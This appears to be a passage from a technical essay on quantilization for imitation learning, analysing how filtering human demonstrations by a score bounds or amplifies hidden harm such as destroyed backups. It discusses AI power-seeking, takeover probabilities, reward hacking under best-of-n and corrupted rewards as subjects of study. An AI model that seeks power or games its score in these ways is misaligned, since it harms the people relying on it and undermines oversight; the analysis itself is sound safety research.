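The scorer determines how close the filter comes to that limit. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rated stories without being told who wrote them, and it favored AI-written stories in a way that human raters did not. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar preference for machine-written summaries, including summaries from smaller models. However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias when a language model had rewritten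 documents that people originally wrote. The result may differ because rewriting keeps much of the original content.

The bound holds for a mixed record as well as for a purely human one, but there is less reason to trust a mixed record as the base. A company may know from ten years of experience how often its administrators destroy data, but that experience is a poor guide to sessions in which they pasted in commands from a model released last month. If fifty administrators use the same assistant, they may also repeat the same mistake, so the record contains fewer independent judgments than it seems to. Jermyn worried that a model might imagine a deceptive AI, and a real one could get into a mixed record directly.

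Keystroke timing can help identify pasted commands in terminal sessions, which may have come from an assistant. The builder can then exclude the assisted sessions or audit them separately. If nearly everyone uses an assistant, excluding all of these sessions may be impractical, and the builder then needs to measure their harm rate separately.

### Why a human base is worth the trouble

Finding a distribution in which little goes wrong is easier than writing down everything that could go wrong, because past results can help the builder find one. A company can add up its losses over ten years without listing every way to lose data. A distribution defined by a formula, such as one that treats all possible plans as equally likely, has no past results to check.

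The base also determines which strategies count as strange. In MIRI's example, an AI that has to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing deaths from some other terminal illness, and a flawed score might rank that plan highly. A human base gives the plan almost no probability, while a base that weights all plans equally gives it as much as any other.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that shows how much this matters. They ask what happens when someone rearranges the scores of the outcomes an agent chooses among. In their Pac-Man example, the agent can die immediately, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0, for example, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

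A quantilizer with p = 1/2 and a base that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3 picks the best outcome two times in three and the second best one time in three. It is more likely to die than survive in the two of six arrangements of scores where death scores highest, and more likely to survive in the other four. The general theorem covers quantilizers with any p and a uniform base, maximizers, satisficers and several other kinds of agent. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many arrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

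Turner and Tadepalli connect this to power because an agent can usually reach more outcomes by staying active and keeping its options open. Under most arrangements of the scores, the agent therefore tends to preserve its options. Choosing at random from the top half doesn't remove this tendency, because a uniform base already gives most of its probability to outcomes that require power.

A human base breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on. Suppose there are again three outcomes. The administrator finishes the task and stops in 98% of sessions, and takes control of additional systems in two different ways, each in 1% of sessions. With p = 1/2, the quantilizer takes control at most 4% of the time, even if those two outcomes score highest. It is therefore more likely to finish and stop under all six arrangements of the scores, whereas with a uniform base it would be more likely to take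 control under four of them.

Because the bound applies to any event, a form of power-seeking that people engage in with probability h can become more likely than not only if p, the fraction of sessions kept, is below 2h. If people attempt some kind of takeover once in a million sessions, it can become more likely than not only if fewer than one session in 500,000 is kept.

Quantilization protects much less against more ordinary ways of gaining power. Administrators sometimes give their own accounts permanent privileges because it saves time later. If they do this in one session in 20, half of the sessions in the top tenth could include it, and a scorer that rewards speed might well favor those sessions.

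## Scoring demonstrations with a learned model

Many tasks have no automatic checks like those the company's scorer uses. For example, only an expert can tell whether a new configuration will be easy to maintain, and no expert will read 100,000 sessions. A common solution is to have experts rate a few thousand sessions and train a model on those ratings to predict the rest. Researchers usually call this a reward model.

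A learned scorer makes mistakes, and keeping the highest-scoring demonstrations tends to select ones it overrates. These mistakes can't raise the limit on hidden harm, but they can eliminate the improvement the filter was supposed to bring.

### The limit on harm holds for any scorer

The proof of the cost bound doesn't use the score, so the same bound applies to a learned scorer as to any other. Even a saboteur who knows which ten sessions destroyed data, and ranks all ten at the top, can't push the cost above it.

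The bound also holds if the scorer was trained on the same sessions it ranks. Reusing training data normally invalidates a statistical guarantee, because a model can memorize its examples. But even a scorer that has memorized every session can't put more than ten destructive ones into the kept set, because the record contains only ten.

Accuracy affects how close the filter comes to the limit. The rate of destructive sessions among those kept is

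(rate in the base) × (share of destructive sessions that pass the filter) / p.

At p = 10%, a random scorer leaves the rate of destructive sessions unchanged, and one that rewards cutting corners could multiply it by ten. If the scorer recognizes careless work and passes only one destructive session in a hundred, the rate falls to a tenth of the administrators' own. A company that knows of some past incidents can roughly estimate the share of destructive sessions that pass by scoring the sessions where those incidents happened and counting how many score above the cutoff.

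The p in the formula is the fraction of sessions that actually pass. Suppose the company sets a fixed threshold at the score that a tenth of last year's sessions exceeded. If the work has changed and only 2% of this year's sessions pass, the cap is 50 rather than 10. Keeping every session that scores within 5% of the best one has the same problem, since any fraction of the sessions could score that high.

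### How harm varies with the score

If each session is plotted with its score on the horizontal axis and its hidden cost on the vertical axis, most points form a cloud with middling scores and little harm. In a favorable case, a thinner tail extends to the right, where sessions score better and still do little harm. The few sessions with the very highest scores have much higher hidden costs, because those administrators got their scores by doing something harmful. A maximizer chooses from those few sessions, whereas a filter with a suitable p keeps mostly sessions from the thinner tail.

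The kept sessions are mostly mediocre if p is too large and come only from the harmful end if it is too small. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of sessions all skipped a backup check to save time. These sessions make up 10% of the kept set when p is 0.1 and all of it when p is 0.01. Both figures are the maximum under the cost bound. Harmful sessions can make up the whole kept set only when p is no larger than their share of the base.

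If harm rises steadily with the score, no choice of p helps much, and the builder needs a different score. A learned scorer can create this problem without anyone intending it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines classifiers that select text for training language models, one of which seems to have learned to associate quality with short text. A scorer with a similar bias would favor short terminal sessions, including those in which the administrator skipped the checks.

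### How selection amplifies the scorer's errors

The effect on quality is a separate matter from hidden cost. Suppose the score is an estimate of how well the administrator did the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let e(x) be the difference between the score and the true quality of session x. The absolute error |e(x)| is never negative, so the proof of the cost bound works for it without any changes. If the mean absolute error under the base D is ε, then among the kept sessions

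E_Q|e| ≤ ε/p.

The same holds for the squared error. If the root-mean-square error under the base is σ, the mean squared error among the kept sessions is at most σ²/p, so their root-mean-square error is at most σ/√p.

| Fraction kept (p) | Limit on mean absolute error, if it is 0.05 in the base | Limit on root-mean-square error, if it is 0.05 in the base |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
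| 1% | 5 | 0.5 |

At p = 1%, the first limit is an error of 5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. The two columns differ because a mean error of 0.05 allows a few very large mistakes. The scorer could score 95% of sessions correctly and give full marks to the other 5%, which are worthless. If all of those land in the top tenth, they make up half of it. That scorer has a root-mean-square error of 0.22, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 would rule it out. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the worst case at p = 10% is a scorer that overrates a tenth of the sessions by 0.16 each. Root-mean-square error is therefore more useful to ask for than mean error.

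A limit on the largest error would be better still, because selection can't raise the error above that limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming such a limit but rejected the assumption because all their examples of faulty rewards violate it. In the boat race described earlier, for example, the circling boat gets a high score while its true performance is close to zero.

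By the same reasoning, the builder loses only a limited amount by using an imperfect scorer. The top fraction p by score has at least as high an average score as the top fraction p by true quality, and the average error in either group is at most σ/√p. The first group's average true quality is therefore at most 2σ/√p lower than the second's, which is 0.32 in the example with p = 10%.

Some loss of this size is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study systems that draw many answers from a language model and use an imperfect scorer to choose among them. They prove that any selection method will, in some cases, fall short of a better strategy by at least σ/(4√p), where 1/p is the better strategy's average density ratio and is at least 16. With σ = 0.05 and p = 1%, this bound is about 0.13.

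These formulas all need the scorer's error relative to true quality. A scorer that has memorized the experts' ratings matches them perfectly but also repeats every mistake in them. The builder can estimate its true error by training the scorer on half of the rated sessions and testing it on the other half, after several experts have carefully rated the test sessions.

### What a correlation is worth

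Builders often know how well a score correlates with quality but not how large its errors are. If the score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a session that scores z standard deviations above average is expected to be r · z standard deviations above average in quality. The expected gain in quality from filtering is then r times the gain in score, with both measured in standard deviations. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the top-scoring tenth of sessions with r = 0.5 raises expected quality by 0.88 standard deviations.

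This rule assumes that the score tracks quality just as well among the best sessions as among ordinary ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound without that assumption. With both gains in standard deviations,

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base. For a filter this is 1/p − 1, or 9 at p = 10%. With r = 0.5, the bound comes to −1.7 standard deviations, so it can't rule out that filtering makes the imitator much worse than the average administrator. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the correlation needed to guarantee any improvement at all.

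| Fraction kept (p) | Gain in score (normal scores) | Gain in quality if r = 0.5 and both are jointly normal | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.99 |

Under the normal assumption, a stricter filter always gives better sessions, but without that assumption it needs a much better scorer to rule out a loss. The last column is a worst case, and any lower correlation can allow a real loss. The example that produces this loss is contrived, with quality rising with the score everywhere except for a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff. Most real scorers probably fall somewhere between the normal assumption and this worst case.

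Fully optimizing a flawed score does much more damage than filtering by it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments in which a flawed score correlated with the true reward under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulator, for example, the score was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. An agent trained only to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In all five environments, unrestricted optimization led to a lower true reward than the base behavior, but adding a well-chosen penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base led to a higher one. A filter doesn't need that penalty, because choosing p already fixes the divergence.

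### Quantilizing when some scores are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues apply quantilization directly to faulty scores. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, but in a share c of the states that reward may be completely wrong. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed rewards, and stays there.

They also assume that good states are common: at most a tenth of the states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on. If the agent picks from the top fraction p, the observed reward is then at least 1 − p. At most a share c/p of those states are corrupt, by the same argument as the cost bound, and in the worst case they are worth nothing. The expected true reward is therefore at least

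(1 − p)(1 − c/p).

A small p raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best choice is p = √c, which guarantees (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent should keep the top 3.2%, and it falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.06 per step. If 1% are corrupt, it should keep the top 10%, and the shortfall can reach 0.19.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward, even if only two states are corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one, and reasons correctly from it, can lose just as much. Neither agent can tell which states are corrupt, so both choose whichever state looks best, which may be a corrupt one. Choosing at random from a larger group of states protects against this.

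The result depends on knowing that corruption is rare. If corruption is unlimited, every possible world has a counterpart in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes exactly the same thing. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case loss is then at least half of the largest possible loss. The cost bound for filtered demonstrations needs no such condition because it is a much weaker guarantee. It only compares the imitator with the administrators and doesn't guarantee that the imitator does well.

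A small experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile and one or more good ones. Good tiles were worth 0.9 per step. The corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles, a standard reinforcement learning agent (Q-learning) observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average reward was 0.009. Quantilizing agents with three different thresholds earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, since a random choice among the best-looking tiles could easily land on the corrupt one. Results varied widely from run to run because each agent picked a tile and stayed there.

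These agents chose evenly among states, whereas a filter on human demonstrations chooses actions in proportion to how often people take them. If thirty administrators find the same trick for inflating their scores, the trick appears in the record at least thirty times. For a human record, c is therefore the share of sessions with badly wrong scores, regardless of how many distinct tricks produced them.

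### Experiments on selecting too hard

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) filtered web text with a simple learned classifier that distinguished ordinary web pages from pages in a collection regarded as high quality. Gao built six training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of the text, and trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on each. Stricter filters started from more raw text so that every training set contained 40 gigabytes, and any decline in performance couldn't come from having less data. A document's chance of being kept rose with its score. This amounts to giving each document a fractional weight, so the cost bound applies to this filter too.

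Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not give the best model. To find out why, Gao measured how much of the remaining text resembled books. That share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the text, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The classifier had learned to recognize one kind of good writing, and the strict filters removed the other kinds.

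A model that scores administrators' sessions could do the same. If the experts mostly rated web-server sessions, the model may learn what a good web-server session looks like and give low scores to excellent database work. The decline Gao found also began while the filter still kept a sizable part of the text, so a moderate p doesn't guarantee better quality.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large enough models, trained for long enough, did best with no filter. They compared a pool of 670 million tokens (word fragments) with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. In this study, stricter filters did leave less data, and the measure was how well the model predicted other text. A model can learn facts and vocabulary from bad writing without writing badly, but an imitator of administrators reproduces what it trains on,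 including the poor sessions. The finding therefore supports broad training before the cloning step more than it supports cloning every session.

The other evidence comes from best-of-n, which draws n answers from a language model and uses the one with the highest score. Picking the best of n is roughly as selective as keeping the top 1/n. Huang and colleagues tested four scorers on school math problems, using each to pick from 8,192 answers by the same small model. The smallest scorer, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with using a single answer. The other three, with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Selection was equally strong each time, so the difference came from the scorers.

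Choosing among fewer answers doesn't always avoid the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) raised n gradually to 512. On the same set of math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, which means the scorer was often rating wrong answers above correct ones.

Their remedy is to penalize unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably too unusual to score reliably, so they subtract a penalty from its score. With the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1% on the math problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer did better on the reasoning tasks, at 22.1%.

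The same penalty could help when ranking demonstrations, and the cost bound still holds as long as the fraction kept stays the same. The penalty would probably do little to filter out sessions that destroy backups, since deleting a folder to free up space looks like ordinary work. It might also remove some of the most inventive sessions.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, and that it may fall from the start. In one test, a language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the scorer was accurate except near the top, where it ranked the answers in reverse. True quality rose and then fell. They also trained small scorers on comparisons from a larger model, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these scorers disagreed with the larger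 model so consistently that the best policy was not to select at all.

The theorem doesn't extend to a hard cutoff. Suppose the top 1% of sessions by score have an average quality of 0.8, the next 9% average 0.4, the next 40% average 0.9 and the bottom half average 0.3. The whole record then averages 0.55, the top half 0.81, the top tenth 0.44 and the top hundredth 0.8. A builder who tried only the whole record, the top half and the top tenth would conclude that filtering beyond the top half lowers quality. Having experts rate some sessions from every part of the score range is safer, because it shows where the scorer fails.

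### How a scorer can still break the bound

The cost bound assumes that the scorer only selects from behavior that would have happened anyway. This assumption can fail if administrators learn what the scorer rewards and change how they work. Suppose the company pays bonuses for high scores, and administrators start deleting old backups to finish sooner. If the share of sessions that destroy data rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the share among the top-scoring tenth could reach 1 in 50. The bound still holds relative to the new behavior, but anyone who multiplies the old rate by ten will expect at most 1 in 1,000. The company can avoid this error by recording the sessions before it introduces the scorer, or by auditing the base distribution again afterward. Everitt and colleagues leave open a related problem, in which an agent's own actions affect how its rewards become corrupted.

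The bound also fails if the builder selects again after the filter. If the imitator attempts each task ten times and the company uses the attempt with the highest score, this second selection can multiply the harm by another factor of ten, which raises the limit on destroyed data to 1 in 100. The same happens if the builder treats the imitator's sessions as a new record, keeps the top tenth and trains again. After four rounds of keeping the top tenth, harm can be multiplied by up to 10,000, and the limit on destroyed data is 100%.

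Using a different scorer for the second selection doesn't improve the worst case, because the bound doesn't depend on the scorer. It may still help in practice, since a session then benefits twice only if both scorers overrate it. A builder who wants both kinds of selection can split the allowance between them. Keeping the top half of the sessions and then using the best of five attempts gives a combined cap of ten (2 × 5), the same as keeping the top tenth with no second selection.

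Choosing among finished imitators is also a form of selection. Suppose the builder trains 20 versions and releases the one with the highest average score. The released version stays within the bound on harm if all 20 do, but if the versions meet the bound only on average, the released one could do up to 20 times as much harm as the bound allows.

Reinforcement learning against the scorer removes the cap, because training can make a rare behavior arbitrarily more likely. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't restore the cap, as the earlier comparison of the two limits showed.

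## Choosing what to rank: whole episodes, single actions, or actions within a task

The builder could rank whole sessions, rank the individual commands within them, or rank each session only against others on the same task. Keeping the top tenth can allow either a tenfold increase in harm or one many orders of magnitude larger, depending on this choice.

### Filtering at every step

Suppose that a session has H steps and that at every step the builder keeps the top fraction p of what administrators do in that situation. Each kept action becomes 1/p times as likely. The server responds to a command in the same way whoever typed it, so its responses don't affect the ratio. A session that contains only kept actions therefore becomes

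(1/p)^H = p^(−H)

times as likely as it was under the base, and the KL divergence can reach H · log(1/p).

With p = 10% and H = 20, the cap is 10^20. The resulting agent produces only sessions in which all 20 commands are among the top tenth for their situations. Administrators would produce such a session about once in 10^20 attempts, so filtering every command at 10% is an extremely strict filter on whole sessions.

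| Steps (H) | Cap if each step keeps 10% | KL limit, nats | Share each step must keep for a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 4.6 | 32% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11.5 | 63% |
| 20 | 10^20 | 46 | 89% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 230 | 98% |

To stay within a factor of 10 over 20 steps, the builder can discard only the worst 11% of commands in each situation. The builder can also filter some steps more heavily than others. Keeping only the best 10% of commands at one decisive step, and all commands at the other steps, gives the same cap of 10.

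Harm reaches the exponential limit only if it depends on a chain of choices. If a single command destroys data and administrators are equally likely to run it at any point, filtering every command multiplies the rate by at most about ten. But suppose destroying data takes four choices in a row: switching to an account with full privileges, mounting the backup volume, turning off the confirmation prompt and deleting a folder. Administrators make each choice one time in ten when they reach it, so they destroy data in 1 session in 10,000. If each choice ranks highest in its situation, filtering every command makes all four certain, and the agent destroys data in every session. Filtering whole sessions at 10% would limit the rate to 1 in 1,000.

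### The case for ranking actions

Reinforcement learning researchers often filter single actions because a score for the whole episode gives every action in it the same credit. If an administrator diagnoses a fault correctly but botches the repair, the session gets a poor score and the filter discards both. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) studies filters that use an action's advantage, which is how much higher the expected total reward is after that action than after what the agent would normally do. Such a filter can keep the correct diagnosis while discarding the botched repair.

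Whole-episode scores can also favor the wrong demonstrations. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, recorded a point wandering around a plane. It scored 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around the goal. The ring was larger than the goal, so a path that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring and scored worse than a path that never came near either. Methods that learn from episode totals never achieved a positive score on this task.

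Sometimes no single episode is good from start to finish. Suppose the night shift diagnoses problems but always repairs them badly, while the day shift takes over problems that someone has already diagnosed and repairs them well. No session contains both a diagnosis and a good repair, so ranking sessions can't find one. A method that judges actions separately can combine the night shift's diagnosis with the day shift's repair, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar example to show that learning from episode totals can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

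Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, propose a filter on actions that is itself a quantilizer at each step. It works as follows:

1. Train a model to estimate the value of each action in each situation, meaning the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and then continues as the demonstrators would.
2. Train a second model to imitate the demonstrators, and draw several actions from it in each situation.
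3. Estimate the values of those actions and find the quantile τ. With τ = 0.9, a tenth of the actions have higher values.
4. Keep the recorded actions whose estimated values exceed that threshold, and clone them.

An exact version makes each action at most 1/(1 − τ) times as likely as it was for the demonstrators in that situation. The builder can also estimate values for the new agent and filter again. The cap on each step doesn't compound over these rounds, because every round filters the original record against the demonstrators' distribution. The cap over an episode of H steps is still (1 − τ)^(−H).

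The method only encourages actions that someone demonstrated, which its inventors describe as a safety benefit when the demonstrators are safe but unfamiliar actions may not be. Rare demonstrated actions can still become routine, however. The guarantee of improvement also has a term that grows with √(ε/(1 − τ)), where ε is the mean squared error of the value estimates. Filtering whole sessions amplifies the scorer's errors in the same way, but here the amplification applies at every step.

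These errors matter because values are harder to estimate than session scores. Grigsby and Qi used a filter that kept only actions with a positive estimated advantage. They found that most estimates were close to zero, so many demonstrations could pass or fail because of randomness in the estimator. The filter rejected more than half of the data in a typical task, and as much as 90% in some cases. If a filter keeps half of the actions in each of 20 situations, the cap for the session is already about a million.

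They also trained more often on the actions with the largest advantages. This helped the agent learn from datasets in which poor steps outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1, but uneven sampling further raises the highest density ratio.

Stitching can also be dangerous because the pieces may be safe only in their original sessions. Suppose some administrators copy a folder to another server and then delete the original, while others skip the copy and compress the folder instead. Skipping the copy and deleting the folder each save time. If the imitator sees only the current state of the disk, it may learn to skip the copy and then delete the folder, which nobody in the record did.

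An imitator given the whole session so far can't do this, but it also stitches less. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching in a simple maze where separate recordings covered the two halves of the best route. A model given only the current position did almost as well as the methods designed for stitching. A model given the whole path so far reproduced the recorded paths and failed completely. When they added recordings that led away from the goal, the first model failed too.

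### When costs add up over steps

A cap on whole sessions is stricter than necessary for some kinds of harm. If the hidden harm is minutes of downtime, for example, a session's total is the sum of the downtime at each step, regardless of which steps occur together.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out the best strategy for costs of this kind and called it quantilal. The model has a finite number of situations with known probabilities of moving between them. Each situation s has a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is zero or positive. Under human behavior the penalty averages at most k. Let Z(s) be the share of time that an agent spends in s, counting later steps for less, and let Z_D(s) be the corresponding share for people. The average penalty is a sum over situations weighted by Z(s), so the proof of the cost bound works with situations in place of sessions. The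 quantilal strategy maximizes

(average reward) − k · (highest value of Z(s)/Z_D(s)).

If the agent could choose its situations freely, it could use an ordinary quantilizer that keeps the top fraction of them. But an agent usually has to pass through some situations to reach others, so a simple cutoff doesn't work. There is always a quantilal strategy that depends only on the current situation, though it may have to choose actions at random.

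*Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy's follow-up, finds such a strategy with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each situation. The constraints keep these shares consistent with how the environment moves from one situation to the next, and exclude situations that people never visit. Each situation also has a constraint for the case where the entire hidden penalty is in that situation. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

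Capping the probability of every session at ten times the human level also caps the time in every situation at ten times the human level, but the reverse doesn't hold. A quantilal agent can therefore combine choices that people rarely combine, as long as no situation becomes too common. This is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harm in each situation. If data is lost only when two rare choices are both made, the description of the situation must record whether the first has been made. Adding more history eventually leads back to ranking whole sessions. The method also requires a complete list of situations and their probabilities, which might exist for a small stock-control problem but not for a server terminal.

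Everitt and colleagues give another multi-step version, for a setting where some states show corrupt rewards. Their agent works out which states supply the reward for each of several fixed policies (rules for acting in every situation). It then picks one of those states at random and follows the associated policy from then on. Picking by state helps because a policy that gets all its reward from one state may have found a corrupt one. They call the agent unsuitable for practical use because it needs extreme amounts of data and memory.

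### Using the imitator many times

The same multiplication can happen across sessions. In MIRI's summary of the original quantilizer paper, Taylor warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A reader commenting on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* gives the example of quantilizing each day of stock trading separately, where correlations between days can make the combined harm exceed the bound for a single day.

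If harms add up across sessions, the imitator's expected total over 1,000 sessions is still at most 1/p times the administrators' total. But suppose the company keeps two copies of every backup and loses data only if both are deleted. Administrators delete a copy in 1 session in 1,000, and each copy is handled in a separate, unrelated session, so they lose the data one time in a million. With p = 10%, the imitator may delete each copy one time in 100, so it could lose the data one time in 10,000, which is 100 times the human rate. With three copies, the factor would be 1,000.

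People may also avoid this in ways that recordings of single sessions don't show. An administrator who deleted one copy on Monday will probably remember it on Thursday, but an imitator that keeps no memory between sessions won't.

Ranking longer units restores the limit of ten. The company could group its 100,000 sessions into 2,000 working weeks of 50 sessions and keep the best 200 weeks. The limit would then cover any harm whose parts all fall within a week, provided the imitator remembers the week so far. However, the selection would be much weaker. If scores are normally distributed and independent from session to session, keeping the top tenth of weeks raises the average session score by only 0.25 standard deviations instead of 1.76, because good and bad sessions within a week mostly cancel out.

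### How whole-episode filtering selects luck

Filtering whole sessions avoids multiplying the cap at every step. But a kept session records both what the administrator did and how the server responded, and the imitator can reproduce only the administrator's actions.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a simple example of how this affects the score. With one choice of numbers, a safe option always scores 0.8, while a gamble scores 1 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise. If people choose each option half the time, the top tenth of the record consists entirely of gambles that succeeded. A model trained to imitate those demonstrations always gambles and scores 0.2 on average, compared with 0.5 for the people it learned from.

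The same bias appears in the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the best-scoring fraction and samples again from a distribution fitted to them. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) finds that when scores are noisy, the method favors options that score well near the top of their range over options that score well on average. The paper also gives a variant that effectively optimizes the average. For demonstrations, a simple way to reduce the bias is to keep them all and weight each one by its score. In the example, the clone would then take the safe option 80% of the time and earn 0.68.

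Luck can also break the bound on hidden harm. Suppose the task is to upgrade a server, and the score records only whether the upgrade finishes that day. Administrators start the upgrade immediately in 20% of sessions and postpone it in the rest. When they start it, the disk has enough room half the time, and 99% of those upgrades finish. In the other half, the disk fills up partway through. Nearly everyone then cancels the upgrade, but 1% delete the backups to make room, after which the upgrade always finishes.

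The share of sessions that succeed is

0.2 × (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 10%,

so keeping the top tenth means keeping exactly the successes. Administrators delete the backups in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 session in 1,000. Among the kept sessions the rate is 1 in 100, just as the bound allows.

An exact clone of those sessions always starts the upgrade immediately, because every successful administrator did. The disk still fills up half the time, and the clone then deletes the backups, because the administrator did so in every kept session where the disk filled up. It therefore destroys data in half of its sessions, 500 times as often as people do.

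The filter removed nearly all the sessions in which an administrator had bad luck and responded sensibly. In 100,000 sessions like these, the disk would fill up in about 10,000. If one careless administrator then deleted the backups and everyone else canceled, the kept set's only example of how to handle a full disk would be deleting the backups, and an exact clone would do that every time the disk filled up.

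The reason is visible in the probability that a clone gives to an action. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | situation, kept) = P(action | situation) × P(kept | situation, action) / P(kept | situation).

If an action multiplies a session's chance of passing the filter by some factor, filtering multiplies the action's probability by the same factor. Starting the upgrade raises the chance of passing from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, and deleting the backups when the disk is full raises it from 1% to 100%, a factor of 100. Multiplying these gives the factor of 500. Between the two actions, the full disk lowers the chance from 50% to 1%, a factor of 1/50, which reduces the ratio in the kept sessions to 10. The clone's ratio stays at 500 because the clone doesn't control how often the disk fills up.

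If the server always responded to the same commands in the same way, the chance of passing the filter would be the same before and after each response. All the intermediate terms would cancel, and the clone's ratio would be exactly 1/p for every kept session with the same starting situation. This also assumes that the clone sees everything in the session that influenced the administrator.

### How predictable the environment has to be

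Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for top-fraction cloning when the environment is almost, but not completely, predictable. Suppose that an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every action in every situation has an expected result, and the actual result differs from it with a probability of at most ε. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the demonstrations reach the cutoff score. An exact clone's average total then falls short of the cutoff by at most

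ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

The starting situation can be arbitrarily random. A nearly identical bound holds for agents that take a desired total as input, and examples show that its dependence on ε/α can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

With 20 steps and α = 10%, the limit is 4,800 · ε, and the maximum total is 20. If surprises happen more often than once in 240 commands, the limit exceeds 20 and the theorem guarantees nothing. For the theorem to guarantee a shortfall of at most one point, surprises can happen at most once in 4,800 commands, or about once in 240 sessions.

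Even that wouldn't protect the backups, because the theorem limits only the loss in score. Surprises occur in 1 session in 240, so an imitator that destroys data at every surprise does so about four times as often as the limit of 1 in 1,000 allows.

Some outcomes seem random only because information is missing. If administrators check the free space before starting an upgrade, a full disk doesn't surprise them, and the session records what careful people do about it. Sessions in which people checked before acting are therefore a better base for this kind of filtering.

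### Taking luck out of the ranking

The bound still holds if luck doesn't affect which sessions the builder keeps. In the upgrade example, the builder could take the sessions that start immediately and keep the best half of those with enough disk space and the best half of those where the disk filled up. This is still a tenth of the record. At most 2% of the kept sessions with a full disk involve deleting the backups. The clone always starts the upgrade and meets a full disk half the time, so it deletes the backups in at most 1 in 100 runs, which is ten times the human rate.

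This clone finishes about half of the upgrades, while the administrators finish a tenth and the clone that selected for luck finishes nearly all. The builder gives up much of the apparent gain, but that part came from deleting backups.

When it is difficult to tell which events in a session were luck, the builder can rank people instead of sessions. Carey notes that to apply quantilizer theory to a task with many steps, the "actions" have to be complete policies. A recorded session is one outcome of a policy, but an administrator comes close to being a policy. Suppose that 500 administrators recorded 200 sessions each. Keeping every session by the 50 with the best average scores also leaves 10,000 sessions, including those in which good administrators had bad luck. Each average covers 200 sessions, so luck has little effect on who is selected. If the company assigns tasks at random, the average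 harm caused by the best 50 is at most ten times the average for all 500, however unpredictable the servers are. The same limit applies to an imitator that matches the best 50 exactly.

Ranking people selects less strongly than ranking sessions, since even the best administrators have mediocre days. If a quarter of the variance in session scores comes from differences between administrators, keeping the top tenth of administrators raises the average score by about 0.87 standard deviations, about half as much as keeping the top tenth of sessions. But some of the gain from ranking sessions is luck that the imitator can't reproduce.

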